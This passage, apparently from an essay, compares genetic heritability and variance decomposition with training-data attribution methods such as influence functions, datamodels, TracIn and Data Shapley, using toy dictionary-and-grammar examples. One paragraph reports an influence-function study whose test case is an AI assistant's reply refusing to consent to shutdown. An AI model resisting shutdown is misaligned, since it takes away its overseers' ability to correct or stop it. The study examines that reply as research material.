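Northcott compares the strains and fertilisers by their sums of squares, which are variances before dividing by the number of cases. The strain means differ from the overall mean by 5, 0 and −5, and the squares of these differences add up to 50. Each strain appears with three fertilisers, so the sum of squares for strain is 3 × 50 = 150. The fertiliser means differ from the overall mean by 30, 0 and −30, so the sum of squares for fertiliser is 3 × 1,800 = 5,400. Fertiliser therefore accounts for 97% of the variation and strain for 3%.

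A farmer might take this as advice to spend her money on fertiliser. Suppose each strain covers a third of her field, each fertiliser is used on a third of each strain, and the average height is 110 cm. She can afford either to plant two thirds of the field with the Expensive strain, which would raise the average to 112.5 cm, or to treat half the field with SuperGro, which would raise it to 117.5 cm, so fertiliser is the better purchase in this case.

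But if prices were different, the same budget might pay for planting the whole field with the Expensive strain, or for raising the share treated with SuperGro from a third to only 40%. The seed would raise the average to 115 cm and the fertiliser only to 113 cm, so she should buy seed. Her best choice depends on the options she has, which have changed even though the field and its sums of squares are the same as before.

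Northcott concludes that the analysis of variance is a poor way to measure a cause's importance, because it takes no account of the alternatives. Bourrat could reply that it was never meant to, since the 97% describes the differences already present in the field. That reply seems right, but it means the farmer can't use the 97% to decide what to buy. For that, she needs the table of heights, her prices and the changes she can afford.

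### When genes and environments go together

The calculations so far assume that genotypes and environments are independent. Experimenters can arrange this in a greenhouse by assigning plants to growing conditions at random, but people's genes and surroundings often go together. Suppose a gene adds 10 points to the test scores of half the children in a town, and a good school adds 10 points to the scores of the half who attend it. Each source alone gives a variance of 25. If admission doesn't depend on the gene, the total variance is 50. If the school admits exactly the children who have the gene, the scores split into two groups 20 points apart, and the total is 100.

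The extra 50 is twice the covariance of genes and environment, which measures how much the two vary together. It arises even though their effects are additive. Someone who wants a single figure for heritability has to decide whether to count this 50 as genetic.

In *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, Lynch and Bourrat (2017) decide whether to count covariance between genes and environment as part of heritability by looking at how it began. In passive covariance, parents give a child both genes and a home, such as one full of books. The child's own genes didn't produce that home, so they leave this covariance out of heritability. In active covariance, children shape their own surroundings. Their example is a gene that makes some children love the smell of books, so those children read more and do better on IQ tests. In reactive covariance, other people treat children differently because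 of a trait their genes produced.

Lynch and Bourrat argue that active and reactive covariance have the same causal structure, because in both, a child's genes change the child's surroundings, which then change the trait. They would count both as part of heritability. In a thought experiment they take from the sociologist Christopher Jencks and his colleagues, a nation refuses to send red-haired children to school, so the genes for red hair lower reading scores. Lynch and Bourrat accept the odd result that the difference in reading is heritable. Lewontin gives a similar chain, from genes to skin colour to discrimination in hiring to lower income, as a reason to distrust heritability.

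Lynch and Bourrat reply that the result seems wrong only because people associate "heritable" with "natural" or "unchangeable", or with moral responsibility. Their rule is consistent, and it suits a researcher who wants to trace differences to their origin. It is much less useful for finding a remedy, because the nation could remove this highly heritable difference in reading by opening its schools to everyone.

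### Why additivity is hard to establish

Heritability has its simplest causal meaning only when the effects of genes and environment are additive, so researchers often test for interaction. If they find no statistically significant interaction, many conclude that the effects are additive. In *Insensitivity of the analysis of variance to heredity-environment interaction* (1990), Wahlsten compared several simple models in which heredity and environment interact, and found that the analysis of variance often missed the interaction. The test has much less power, or chance of detecting a real effect, for interactions than for the average effect of either cause.

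Suppose that one strain of wheat grows 10 cm taller than another in good soil but only 6 cm taller in poor soil. Its average advantage is 8 cm, and the interaction, the difference between the two advantages, is 4 cm. If a researcher plants equal numbers in all four combinations of strain and soil, random variation among the plants makes the estimate of the interaction twice as uncertain as the estimate of the average advantage. Because the interaction is also half as large, the researcher needs 16 times as many plants to detect it as reliably as the average advantage.

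Lewontin adds that a study of one population usually covers only a narrow range of environments, so it tends to underestimate the interaction over the whole range. Two curved norms of reaction can look almost parallel within that narrow range and cross outside it. A small interaction in the data is therefore weak evidence that the effects are additive in other environments.

Sesardic argues that additivity is more common than Lewontin suggests, and cites researchers who report little interaction in human behaviour. Oftedal objects that this only shifts the burden of proof, and that some of those researchers just assume, as is usual in their field, that interactions are small. Wahlsten's result also weakens Sesardic's evidence, because studies with too few participants would find little interaction even if it existed.

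Changing the scale can make an interaction disappear. For example, taking logarithms turns effects that multiply into effects that add. Wahlsten warns that such transformations also change the causal model and can hide relationships that are useful in practice. A gardener who wants taller plants still needs to know how many centimetres a fertiliser adds to each strain.

### Predicting the next generation

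Heritability works best for predicting the results of breeding, which Shen and Feldman note was its original use in agriculture. In the standard formula, the expected gain in the next generation equals the narrow-sense heritability times the chosen parents' average advantage over the population. Suppose ears of corn in a field average 200 g, and the breeder keeps seed from plants whose ears average 240 g. If the narrow-sense heritability is 0.3, the next generation should average about 212 g under the same conditions.

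A heritability estimate applies only to the population and conditions in which it was measured, but this matters little to the breeder, who is asking about that population in those conditions. The prediction also doesn't require saying how many grams of an ear came from its genes. Lewontin accepts this use as legitimate but considers it of little practical importance for humans, whose societies change much faster than their genes.

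Researchers still estimate heritability in behaviour genetics and in genome-wide association studies, which search many people's DNA for variants associated with a trait. Shen and Feldman argue that Lewontin's criticism remains a fundamental problem for anyone who uses these estimates to explain causes. They cite recent work by Privé and colleagues showing that polygenic scores, which add up the estimated effects of many variants to predict a person's trait, are also specific to the population.

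Lu and Bourrat suggest supplementing the usual estimate with the effect of a stated intervention. In their example of plants with gene-environment interaction, researchers would report the heritability of 50% and add that the variance would fall by 66% if all the plants had genotype 1 and by 34% if they all had genotype 2. To calculate these effects, they need to know how each genotype responds to each environment, which the usual estimate doesn't show. The two percentages are still local, because they would change if the plants grew at other temperatures.

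## Which question does each attribution method answer?

Suppose a developer trains small models to translate from an invented language, and the corpus contains only two documents, A and B. Let V(S) be the score, from 0 to 1, that a model reaches on a translation test after training on the set of documents S. The score is 0 with neither document and 1 with both.

The two documents could combine in several ways. If A is a dictionary and B is a grammar, the model may need both to translate anything, so each alone gives 0. If A and B are copies of the same phrasebook, either alone gives 1. If they are phrasebooks that cover different halves of the test, each alone gives 1/2. The main attribution methods then give A and B these scores:

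| Method | Both needed | Either suffices | Effects add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one document from the pair (leave-one-out) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Add one document to an empty corpus | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Linear datamodel with inclusion rate p | p and p | 1 − p and 1 − p | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Credit along the training path, A first | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
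| Data Shapley | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Every method gives the same score when the effects of training documents add together. Otherwise, the same dictionary can score anything from 0 to 1, depending on the method. Most of the variation comes from the choice of baseline, just as Northcott's figures for a corn plant depended on which other seeds and fertilisers he compared it with.

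### Removing a document or reducing its weight

The leave-one-out effect, V(D) − V(D without i), measures how much of the ability is lost when document i is removed and the rest of the corpus is kept. This is useful to a developer deciding whether to delete a document, but the scores aren't shares of the ability. The dictionary and the grammar score 1 each because removing either destroys the whole ability, so their scores total 2 even though the whole ability is worth only 1. The two copies score 0 each because removing one leaves the other, just as no single vote changed the unanimous committee's decision.

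A researcher could also train on one document alone and compare the result with an untrained model. This also measures the difference a document makes, but it can give the opposite score. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* uses both comparisons. Its main score for a group of examples is the information about a prediction that a model would lose without them. Because this score takes a lot of computation, the paper substitutes the information that a model would gain from the group alone, and proves that the two scores nearly agree when the data are very noisy. A very noisy example reveals little, so there is little for another example to duplicate. For the two phrasebooks, however, the substitution would change each score from 0 to 1.

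*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions from robust statistics into deep learning, as an approximation to leave-one-out that takes less compute. An influence function estimates how the model would change if one example counted slightly more or less in training. The calculation uses derivatives at the trained parameters and needs no retraining.

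Deng and colleagues set out the derivation. Training on n examples looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, and minimise

(1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ; θ) + ε ℓ(z; θ).

If ε is 0, nothing changes, and if ε is −1/n, the example drops out. Near ε = 0, the best weights move at the rate −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z). The gradient ∇ℓ(z) lists how the example's loss responds to a small increase in each weight. The Hessian H is a matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained weights. For any behaviour f that depends on the weights, such as the loss on a test case, this gives

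f(without z) − f(with z) ≈ (1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z).

A model with a single weight, θ, shows how close the approximation can be. Suppose θ is fitted to the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12, and the loss on each number is half its squared distance from θ. The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 6. Here H is 1 and the gradient for the number 12 is 6 − 12 = −6, so the influence function predicts that removing 12 would change θ by −6/4 = −1.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of 2, 4 and 6 is 4. With n numbers, the estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true change, so with a thousand numbers it is only 0.1% too small.

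An influence function therefore measures the effect of a very small change to the trained model's data, with the trained model as the baseline. It can have the same problem with copies as leave-one-out. If one phrasebook supplies everything the model needs, slightly reducing the weight of the other makes no difference. The approximation can also fail for a group of examples. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out that removing many examples may move the model's best weights a long way, and they add second-order terms to correct for this.

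The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it, which is generally untrue of neural networks. Koh and Liang found that the approximation could still be informative for such models, but Deng and colleagues note that Koh and Liang tested only small networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues) made the calculation feasible for the large language models that Anthropic studied. One test case was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, they shared the reply's theme. In one, a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and in another, a man struggles to survive in a desert.

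Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions for neural networks match the results of retraining poorly. Other researchers have reinterpreted them as estimates of roughly how the trained model would shift if one example counted for more while the model stayed close to its present state. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect the method to miss important nonlinear developments during training. If in-context learning depends on such a development, a document could be essential to it and still have little measured influence on the finished model.

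### Averaging over random corpora

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, went to the opposite extreme and trained a huge number of models. To explain predictions on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training pictures, they trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the pictures. One classifier took 17 seconds to train on a single chip. For each test picture, they recorded the margin by which every classifier favoured the right label over the best wrong one. They then fitted the formula

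predicted margin = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ,

where xᵢ is 1 if training picture i was in the random half and 0 if it wasn't. Their fitting procedure favours solutions in which most coefficients are zero, on the assumption that most pictures don't matter to any one prediction.

Each coefficient is again the difference a document makes, but averaged over many corpora. Suppose the developer includes each document independently with probability p, and fits the formula without pushing coefficients towards zero. The coefficient for A is the average score of models trained with A minus the average score of models trained without it. A dictionary helps only if the grammar is also present, which happens with probability p, so its coefficient is p. One copy of a phrasebook helps only if the other copy is absent, so its coefficient is 1 − p.

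A datamodel coefficient corresponds to the average effect of a genotype. In the imaginary disorder that requires both a certain genotype and an ordinary diet, the rate of illness is higher among people with the genotype by q, the proportion of people who eat that diet. Heritability is a different quantity because it also depends on how common the genotype is. Ilyas and colleagues stress that a datamodel describes the whole class of models that a training procedure can produce. A coefficient therefore describes a population of models, and it can change with the inclusion rate even if the documents and the training procedure stay the same.

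The inclusion rate strongly affects which documents look important. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a typical picture of a plane against a blue sky. If every random subset contains nearly all the training pictures, it always includes many similar planes, so no single picture gets much weight even if the planes together matter a great deal. Smaller subsets sometimes lack the whole group, and the fit then divides the group's effect among its members. But when the prediction for an unusual picture depends on a few training examples, small subsets make those examples hard to identify.

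At a rate of 90%, the two phrasebooks score 0.1 each, and the dictionary and the grammar score 0.9 each. At 10%, the scores are reversed. Neither score is the dictionary's true importance, because each measures its effect in a different population of corpora.

### Adding up the steps of one training run

All the methods so far concern changes to the training set. As *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes, TracIn is different. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, developed it to trace one training run from beginning to end. In the idealised version, each step uses a single example, and a researcher measures the loss on a test case z′ before and after the step. The credit for a training example z is the sum, over all the steps t that use it, of

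ℓ(w_t, z′) − ℓ(w_{t+1}, z′),

where w_t stands for the model's weights at step t. Suppose the loss falls from 5 to 3 on a step with A, rises to 3.5 on a step with B, and falls to 1 on another step with A. Then A gets 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 and B gets −0.5. The total is 4, which is exactly the fall in loss over the whole run. The baseline, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, is the model with its random starting weights.

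Real training processes a batch of examples at each step, because taking them one at a time would be far too slow. Pruthi and colleagues see no obvious way to divide a batch's effect on the loss exactly. They therefore use the fact that a small step changes the loss by approximately

η ∇ℓ(w_t, z′) · ∇ℓ(w_t, z),

where η is the step size. The product is positive if the training example and the test case call for similar changes to the weights. In ordinary gradient descent, a batch's gradient is the average of its members' gradients, so this approximation can be divided among them. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the approximate changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978 with the real ones.

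Replaying every step would be impractical for a long run, so the usual version of TracIn computes the gradients only at a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this may make the estimates less accurate. The scores can still help find wrong labels, though this doesn't require them to be true shares of anything. Pruthi and colleagues gave a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training pictures wrong labels and ranked each picture by its influence on its own loss. More than 80% of the wrong labels appeared in the first fifth of the ranking, compared with less than 50% for two older methods.

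### Are gradient steps a common currency?

Sober argued that genes and environment have no common currency for measuring how much each contributes to a plant's height. Training documents seem to have one, because every document affects the model by changing its weights. The final weights are exactly the starting weights plus the sum of all the changes. If each training step uses one example, an engineer can record which example produced which change, much as an observer could count the bricks that each of two bricklayers laid.

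This is a record of changes to weights, but the question is about an ability. Suppose a model gets a sentence's vocabulary right with probability a and its grammar right with probability b, and its accuracy is a × b. Both probabilities start at 0. Training on the dictionary raises a to 1, and training on the grammar book raises b to 1.

If the model trains on the dictionary first, accuracy stays at 0 because b is still 0. Accuracy then rises to 1 when the model trains on the grammar, so the grammar gets all the credit. If the grammar comes first, the dictionary gets all the credit. Yet in either order, the dictionary raises a by 1 and the grammar raises b by 1.

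Accuracy in this example is as hard to divide as the distance Sober's cannonball travels. Raising a by 0.1 adds nothing to accuracy when b is 0 and adds 0.1 when b is 1. Gradient steps therefore provide a common unit for measuring changes to the weights, but not for measuring an ability that depends nonlinearly on those weights.

In real training, earlier documents also affect how later ones change the model, because the algorithm computes each gradient from the current weights. Pruthi and colleagues saw signs that the model's state matters. When they looked for wrong labels using the 30th checkpoint, more deer and frogs ranked near the top, while more trucks did when they used the 150th. They suggest that the model probably learns different classes at different times.

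Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* that advertisers have a similar problem. A display advert may make people more responsive to a later search advert, but a common rule gives all the credit for a sale to the last advert clicked. Path credit likewise gives all the credit to the later of two documents that the model needs together, though when the documents are copies it gives all the credit to the first.

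Mixing the documents reduces this effect. If training alternates between the dictionary and the grammar, raising a and then b by 0.1 at a time, the dictionary gets 0.45 of the credit and the grammar gets 0.55. Both shares approach 1/2 as the steps get smaller. If thousands of documents on vocabulary and thousands on grammar appear in random order, each raising its factor by the same amount, each group also gets about half. But the credit for any single document still depends on when it appears. A vocabulary document near the end of training, when b is almost 1, gets far more credit than an identical document near the beginning.

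Pruthi and colleagues say the checkpoint version is in a sense better than the ideal one, because it ignores the order in which the run used the examples. That helps someone who wants scores that hold for other runs. But path credit looked like a contribution because it recorded what happened in this run, and the checkpoint version loses part of that record.

Of the methods in the table, the ideal version of TracIn comes closest to measuring a contribution. It records how much the loss actually changed while the model was training on each document. But that change may also depend on documents the model saw earlier, and TracIn gives them no credit for it. Similarly, a safe-deposit box with two locks opens when the second key is turned, but the first key was also needed.

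### What the Shapley axioms buy

One way to remove the dependence on order is to average over every possible order. For the dictionary and the grammar, this gives 1/2 each. The result is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of cooperation. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data and called it Data Shapley. With n documents, the value of document i is

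φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, |S| is the number of documents in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. In other words, the formula finds the average gain from adding i to sets of each size, then averages over the sizes. Each gain compares two trained models, so Data Shapley also measures a difference made, but averaged over baselines from an empty corpus to the whole corpus without i.

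An exact calculation would require training a model on every subset of the corpus. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orderings of the examples, add the examples one by one, and record the gain from each. For each ordering, they stop adding examples once more would make little difference.

Ghorbani and Zou argue that an equitable value should satisfy three conditions. An example that never changes the score, whichever others are present, should get 0. Two examples that always have the same effect should get equal values. If a test has several parts, an example's value for the whole test should be the sum of its values for the parts.

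Leave-one-out satisfies all three conditions in *Data Shapley* (2019), although the paper says it doesn't. A document that never changes the score has a leave-one-out effect of 0, interchangeable documents have equal effects, and effects on the parts of a test add up to the effect on the whole. Leave-one-out fails a fourth condition, efficiency, which *Data Banzhaf* (2022) lists among the Shapley axioms. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the score for the full dataset, but the leave-one-out effects of the dictionary and the grammar add up to 2, which is not that score. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four conditions.

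Semivalues are the family of values that remain when efficiency is not required. They differ in how much weight they give to sets of each size. According to *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026), Data Shapley weights all sizes equally, while leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest. Data Banzhaf treats every subset as equally likely, which is the same as including each document with probability 1/2.

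Data Shapley is also the average of the datamodel effects over different inclusion rates. As the inclusion rate p ranges evenly from 0 to 1, p and 1 − p both average 1/2. The general result, for any number of documents, follows from a formula in *Beta Shapley* (2021) that writes the weights on set sizes as an average over a single rate. The result changes if each document has its own unknown rate, as *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) assumes for players in a game. If a model needs all three documents, each document gets 1/3, the Shapley value, when we average over one common rate, and 1/4, the Banzhaf value, when we average over separate rates.

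The axioms ensure that the shares add up to the total, that interchangeable documents get equal shares, and that the division is consistent across the parts of a test. The total itself depends on a baseline. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) notes that most such calculations assume a score of 0 for an empty dataset. But an untrained model would get about 25% on a test with four possible answers to each question, so the shares could divide only the improvement over 25%.

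Other reasonable axioms give different answers. The same paper mentions the core, the set of divisions in which no group gets less than it could have produced alone. For the dictionary and the grammar, any split of 1 qualifies, including 0.99 and 0.01. For two copies of a phrasebook, no split qualifies, because each copy alone could produce 1. These axioms give a single answer, 1/2 and 1/2, only when the effects add.

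### How packaging changes the shares

A Shapley share depends on what counts as one document. Suppose again that a model needs both a dictionary, A, and a grammar, B. A's share is 1/2. If someone splits the grammar into two files and the model needs both halves, each of the three files is equally likely to come last and complete the set, so A's share falls to 1/3.

If someone instead adds a second copy of the whole grammar, A's share rises to 2/3. In four of the six possible orders, at least one copy is already there when A is added, so A completes a working set. The two copies get 1/6 each. The dictionary and the information available to the model are the same in all three arrangements.

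A's leave-one-out effect, by contrast, is 1 in all three cases, because the model can't translate without the dictionary. But the effects of the grammar files do vary, from 1 for each half to 0 for each copy. A researcher could avoid this by removing all the grammar files together, which always lowers the score by 1.

The choice of packaging matters because web text has no natural unit. One site may publish a manual as a single page, and another may spread it over forty. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) describes a related weakness of Data Shapley values as fundamental, because they apply only to one fixed dataset. Heritability also applies only to the population in which a geneticist measures it. But a geneticist starts with separate plants or people, while whoever prepares a corpus can decide where each document begins and ends.

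### Can a convention be fair without measuring causes?

Defenders of Data Shapley can reply that its purpose is to divide money. Ghorbani and Zou ask how to compensate a thousand patients whose medical records trained a model to predict heart disease. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) likewise presents the Shapley value as a way to attribute profit fairly. If a product earns $1,000 and needs data from two people, $500 each is a reasonable division, since neither could have earned anything without the other. The two people can accept this division without believing that each person's data caused half of the product's success.

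Courts also allocate responsibility by rules that can be just without measuring causal shares. Luo and colleagues cite *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, a 2011 case about a cancer victim who had been exposed to asbestos both at work and in the general environment. The workplace exposure had raised the risk by only about 18%, but the UK Supreme Court assigned it full responsibility because it had "materially increased the risk".

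This reply seems right about payment, but owners could then profit from how they package their data. The grammar's owner could split it into two files that are useless separately and raise her share from 1/2 to 2/3. Where either of two phrasebooks would suffice, one owner could get the same increase by submitting a second copy. A contract could prevent both tricks by counting each owner only once. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) looks for payment rules that don't reward copying and compares how they weight groups of different sizes.

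A researcher can't use a contract to settle where in-context learning comes from. If dividing a file changes a document's share from 1/2 to 1/3, the share can't describe how that document produced the ability.

### Giving interactions their own score

Data Shapley assigns the two documents 1/2 each in all three columns of the table, but deleting one could remove the whole ability, half of it or none of it. A developer who is about to delete one therefore also needs to know the interaction between the documents, which is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. It is 1 when the ability requires both documents, −1 when either suffices and 0 when their effects add. Interaction indices extend this measure to larger sets by averaging the interaction over different combinations of the other documents.

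MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris recommend scoring interactions separately when researchers study the inputs or internal parts of a trained model. They give the example of a program that detects whether a long sentence is in French. Replacing any one word with an English word makes almost no difference, but replacing all of them does. Their method starts with the average output, adds a term for each input, then one for each pair, and so on. They warn that researchers who don't measure interactions are assuming there are none.

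The same breakdown works for documents. If a developer includes the dictionary and the grammar independently with probability p, the score of 1 for a model trained on both is the sum of these terms:

| Inclusion rate | Average score | Dictionary | Grammar | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

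Giving the interaction its own score avoids dividing it arbitrarily between the documents, but the score still needs a baseline. At an inclusion rate of 90%, the interaction looks negligible even though neither document is useful alone, because most corpora contain both documents and the average score already includes most of their joint effect.

To check for interactions with little compute, MacLeod and colleagues also suggest removing several components together and comparing the effect with the sum of the separate effects. A mismatch proves that some of the components interact, but a match is weaker evidence that they don't, because interactions can cancel out.

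### A rule for two risk factors

Luo and colleagues propose a rule for dividing responsibility when two causes interact. Their example is a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. The published risks of the disease are 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. If each exposure's share were the fraction of the risk that removing it would eliminate, the shares would add up to well over 100%, as they do with Pearce and Greenland's asbestos figures.

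Their main rule depends on what kind of patient the worker was. If he would have fallen ill only from both exposures together, each gets 50% of the responsibility. Each also gets 50% if either alone would have been enough. If only one of them could have made him ill, that one gets 100%, and if he would have fallen ill anyway, both get 0%. Nobody can observe which kind of patient he was, so Luo and colleagues average over the possibilities. Assuming that the risks reflect the effects of the exposures and that neither exposure ever prevents cancer, smoking's share is

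(4.51 + 0.95 − 0.67 − 0.12) / (2 × 4.51) = 51.77%.

Asbestos gets 45.57%, and the remaining 2.66% goes to background causes. The two exposures' shares are the Shapley values of the risks, divided by 4.51%.

The rates don't determine how many patients belong to each kind. Between 67% and 79% needed both exposures, and up to 12% would have fallen ill from either one alone. Luo and colleagues prove that this uncertainty cancels out under their rule, so the shares are exact. This improves on adding up removal effects because it connects the shares to what would have happened to individual patients.

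But the equal split is an assumption, and the same data give different shares under other rules. One alternative from Luo and colleagues assigns more responsibility to the patient's background, which leaves smoking with 33% and asbestos with 30%. Another treats exposure at work as more blameworthy and gives asbestos 56–57% and smoking 40–41%. The data can show, within limits, how often the causes worked together, but dividing those cases between the causes requires choosing a rule. Luo and colleagues leave that choice to the legal or practical context.

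The rule would be harder to apply to training data. It assumes that neither cause ever prevents the outcome, whereas some data make a model worse. When Ghorbani and Zou valued records from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre got a clearly negative value. They suspect this was because age, the best predictor elsewhere, didn't distinguish patients from healthy people there. The number of possible response patterns also grows very fast as causes are added. Two causes allow 16 patterns (six if neither ever prevents the outcome), three allow 256 and four allow 65,536.

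## If an additive model predicts well, do documents act separately?

A large corpus contains too many groups of documents for anyone to measure every interaction, but a result from Ilyas and colleagues suggests that this may not matter much. Their linear datamodels have no terms for pairs or larger groups of pictures, yet their predicted margins for models trained on new random halves of CIFAR-10 had a correlation above 0.99 with the real margins. This accuracy does not by itself show that the pictures act separately.

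Geneticists have argued over the same inference. Adding up the separate effects of genes often accounts for most of the genetic variation in a trait, but geneticists disagree about whether this means interactions between genes are unimportant.

### Narrow-sense heritability and the additive share

People have two copies of most genes, and a gene can have several variants, called alleles. To calculate narrow-sense heritability, a geneticist counts how many copies of each allele a person carries (0, 1 or 2) and predicts the trait as a constant plus a fixed amount for each copy of that allele. The geneticist chooses the amounts that minimize the average squared error. The variance of the resulting predictions is the additive genetic variance, and narrow-sense heritability is this variance divided by the total variance of the trait.

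The additive share is calculated the same way, with inclusion indicators (the 1s and 0s of a linear datamodel) in place of allele counts. It is the variance of the best linear datamodel's predictions divided by the variance of the output across random training sets.

Variation between training seeds (the random starting weights and data order) is the counterpart of developmental noise, the small differences between genetically identical flies in the same bottle. Suppose the choice of documents produces a variance of 4, of which a linear datamodel captures 3, and the seeds add 6. For single training runs, the additive share is 3/10, or 30%, which corresponds to narrow-sense heritability. Averaging many runs on each training set removes the seed noise and raises the share to 3/4, or 75%, which corresponds to additive variance as a share of genetic variance alone. Ilyas and colleagues compared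 their predictions with averages over 100 models per training set, so a correlation of 0.99 doesn't mean they could predict a single run as well.

Both calculations normally assume independence. Geneticists assume that knowing one allele doesn't help predict which others a person carries, and a researcher fitting a datamodel draws each document at random. Real corpora don't meet this assumption. A web crawler that finds a dictionary and a grammar on the same site will usually collect both or neither. If it always does, the presence of the dictionary predicts the model's score perfectly, and the additive share is 100%, even though the model needs both documents. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, note that dependence between genes can also make an interaction look like the effect of single genes.

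### When a model needs every document

Suppose a model scores 1 if its training set contains all of k particular documents, and 0 otherwise. If the developer includes each document independently with probability p, the model scores 1 with probability p^k, so the variance of its score is p^k(1 − p^k).

Each document helps only if the other k − 1 are also there, so its datamodel coefficient is p^(k−1). Each document adds p(1 − p) times its squared coefficient to the variance that the linear datamodel captures, so the k documents together add k p^(2k−1)(1 − p). Dividing by the total variance gives

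additive share = k p^(k−1)(1 − p) / (1 − p^k).

| Documents needed | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 67% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 1% | 59% | 96% |

None of these documents has any effect alone, yet a linear datamodel can capture almost all of the variance or almost none. With ten documents and an inclusion rate of 99%, it captures 96%, because nearly every training set has all ten or lacks just one. It predicts a score near 1 for a complete set and near 0 for a set missing one document. For a set missing two, it predicts about −0.8, which is an impossible score, but such sets are too rare to affect the average error much. The imaginary disorder that required both a genotype and a diet behaved the same way when one cause was rare and the other common.

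The same formula applies to documents that can replace one another, with p and 1 − p exchanged, because the model fails only if all of them are missing. For two copies of a phrasebook, the additive share is 95% at an inclusion rate of 10%, 67% at 50% and 18% at 90%. If training sets contain most of the corpus, documents that work only in combination therefore look nearly additive, while copies look strongly interactive.

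A large interaction can also have little effect on the additive share at an inclusion rate of one half. Suppose each of ten documents adds 0.05 to a score, and having all ten adds a further 0.5. A model trained on the full corpus scores 1, and half of that comes from the interaction. But only about one random half in a thousand contains all ten documents, so the interaction contributes little variance and the additive share is 96%. Yet the same datamodel predicts a score of only 0.51 for the full corpus.

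### What does a linear datamodel leave out?

In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what a linear datamodel recovers. Like MacLeod and colleagues, they break a model's output into an average and terms for single documents, pairs and larger groups. They scale the terms so that each term's variance equals its squared coefficient. If the developer includes each document independently of the others, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the output's total variance.

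The best linear datamodel provably recovers the single-document terms, which give each document's average effect. Its mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients for groups of two or more documents. When the dictionary and the grammar are each included half the time, their two single-document coefficients and the pair's coefficient are all 0.25. The three terms therefore have equal variance, and the linear datamodel captures two of them, which gives the 67% in the table.

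Fitting a datamodel can take hundreds of thousands of trained models, so Saunshi and colleagues found a way to estimate its error without fitting one. They train models on pairs of overlapping training sets. To make the second set of a pair, they leave each picture in or out as before with probability ρ, and otherwise draw it again. They then multiply the outputs of the two models together and average over many pairs. Redrawing shrinks a single picture's term by a factor of ρ, a pair's by ρ² and a group of three's by ρ³, so the average is

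B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + B₃ρ³ + …,

where Bⱼ is the sum of the squared coefficients for groups of j pictures. A curve fitted to the averages at a few values of ρ gives estimates of B₀ and B₁. Subtracting both from the average squared output leaves the residual, which is everything the best linear datamodel would miss. The number of models this requires doesn't grow with the number of training pictures.

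Saunshi and colleagues applied the method to CIFAR-10, using random halves of 10,000 training images. They trained 12,000 models for each of three degrees of overlap, with ten seeds per training set, and measured the margins on 1,000 test images. For almost half of the test images, the residual was less than 10% of the average squared margin. They conclude that a good linear fit exists for most images.

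Those percentages are relative to the average squared margin, which includes the square of the mean, so they are not shares of variance. Suppose the margin on one picture averages 5 and has a variance of 1, all of it from interactions. The additive share of the variance is 0, but the residual is only 1/26, or about 4%, of the average squared margin. Saunshi and colleagues also found that the fit was best for pictures that the models got confidently right or wrong, and much worse for pictures near the decision boundary. Dividing by the average squared margin would tend to produce this pattern even if the additive share were the same for every picture.

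### Correlation and explained variance

The correlation of 0.99 needs similar care, because Ilyas and colleagues pooled all the test pictures. Two pictures might have margins that average 10 and −10, each with a variance of 1 across training sets. A formula that always predicted each picture's average would explain none of that variance, yet its pooled correlation with the real margins would be 0.995. Ilyas and colleagues also plot three randomly chosen pictures separately, and the relationship is linear within each. This is better evidence for additivity than the pooled correlation, but it covers only three pictures.

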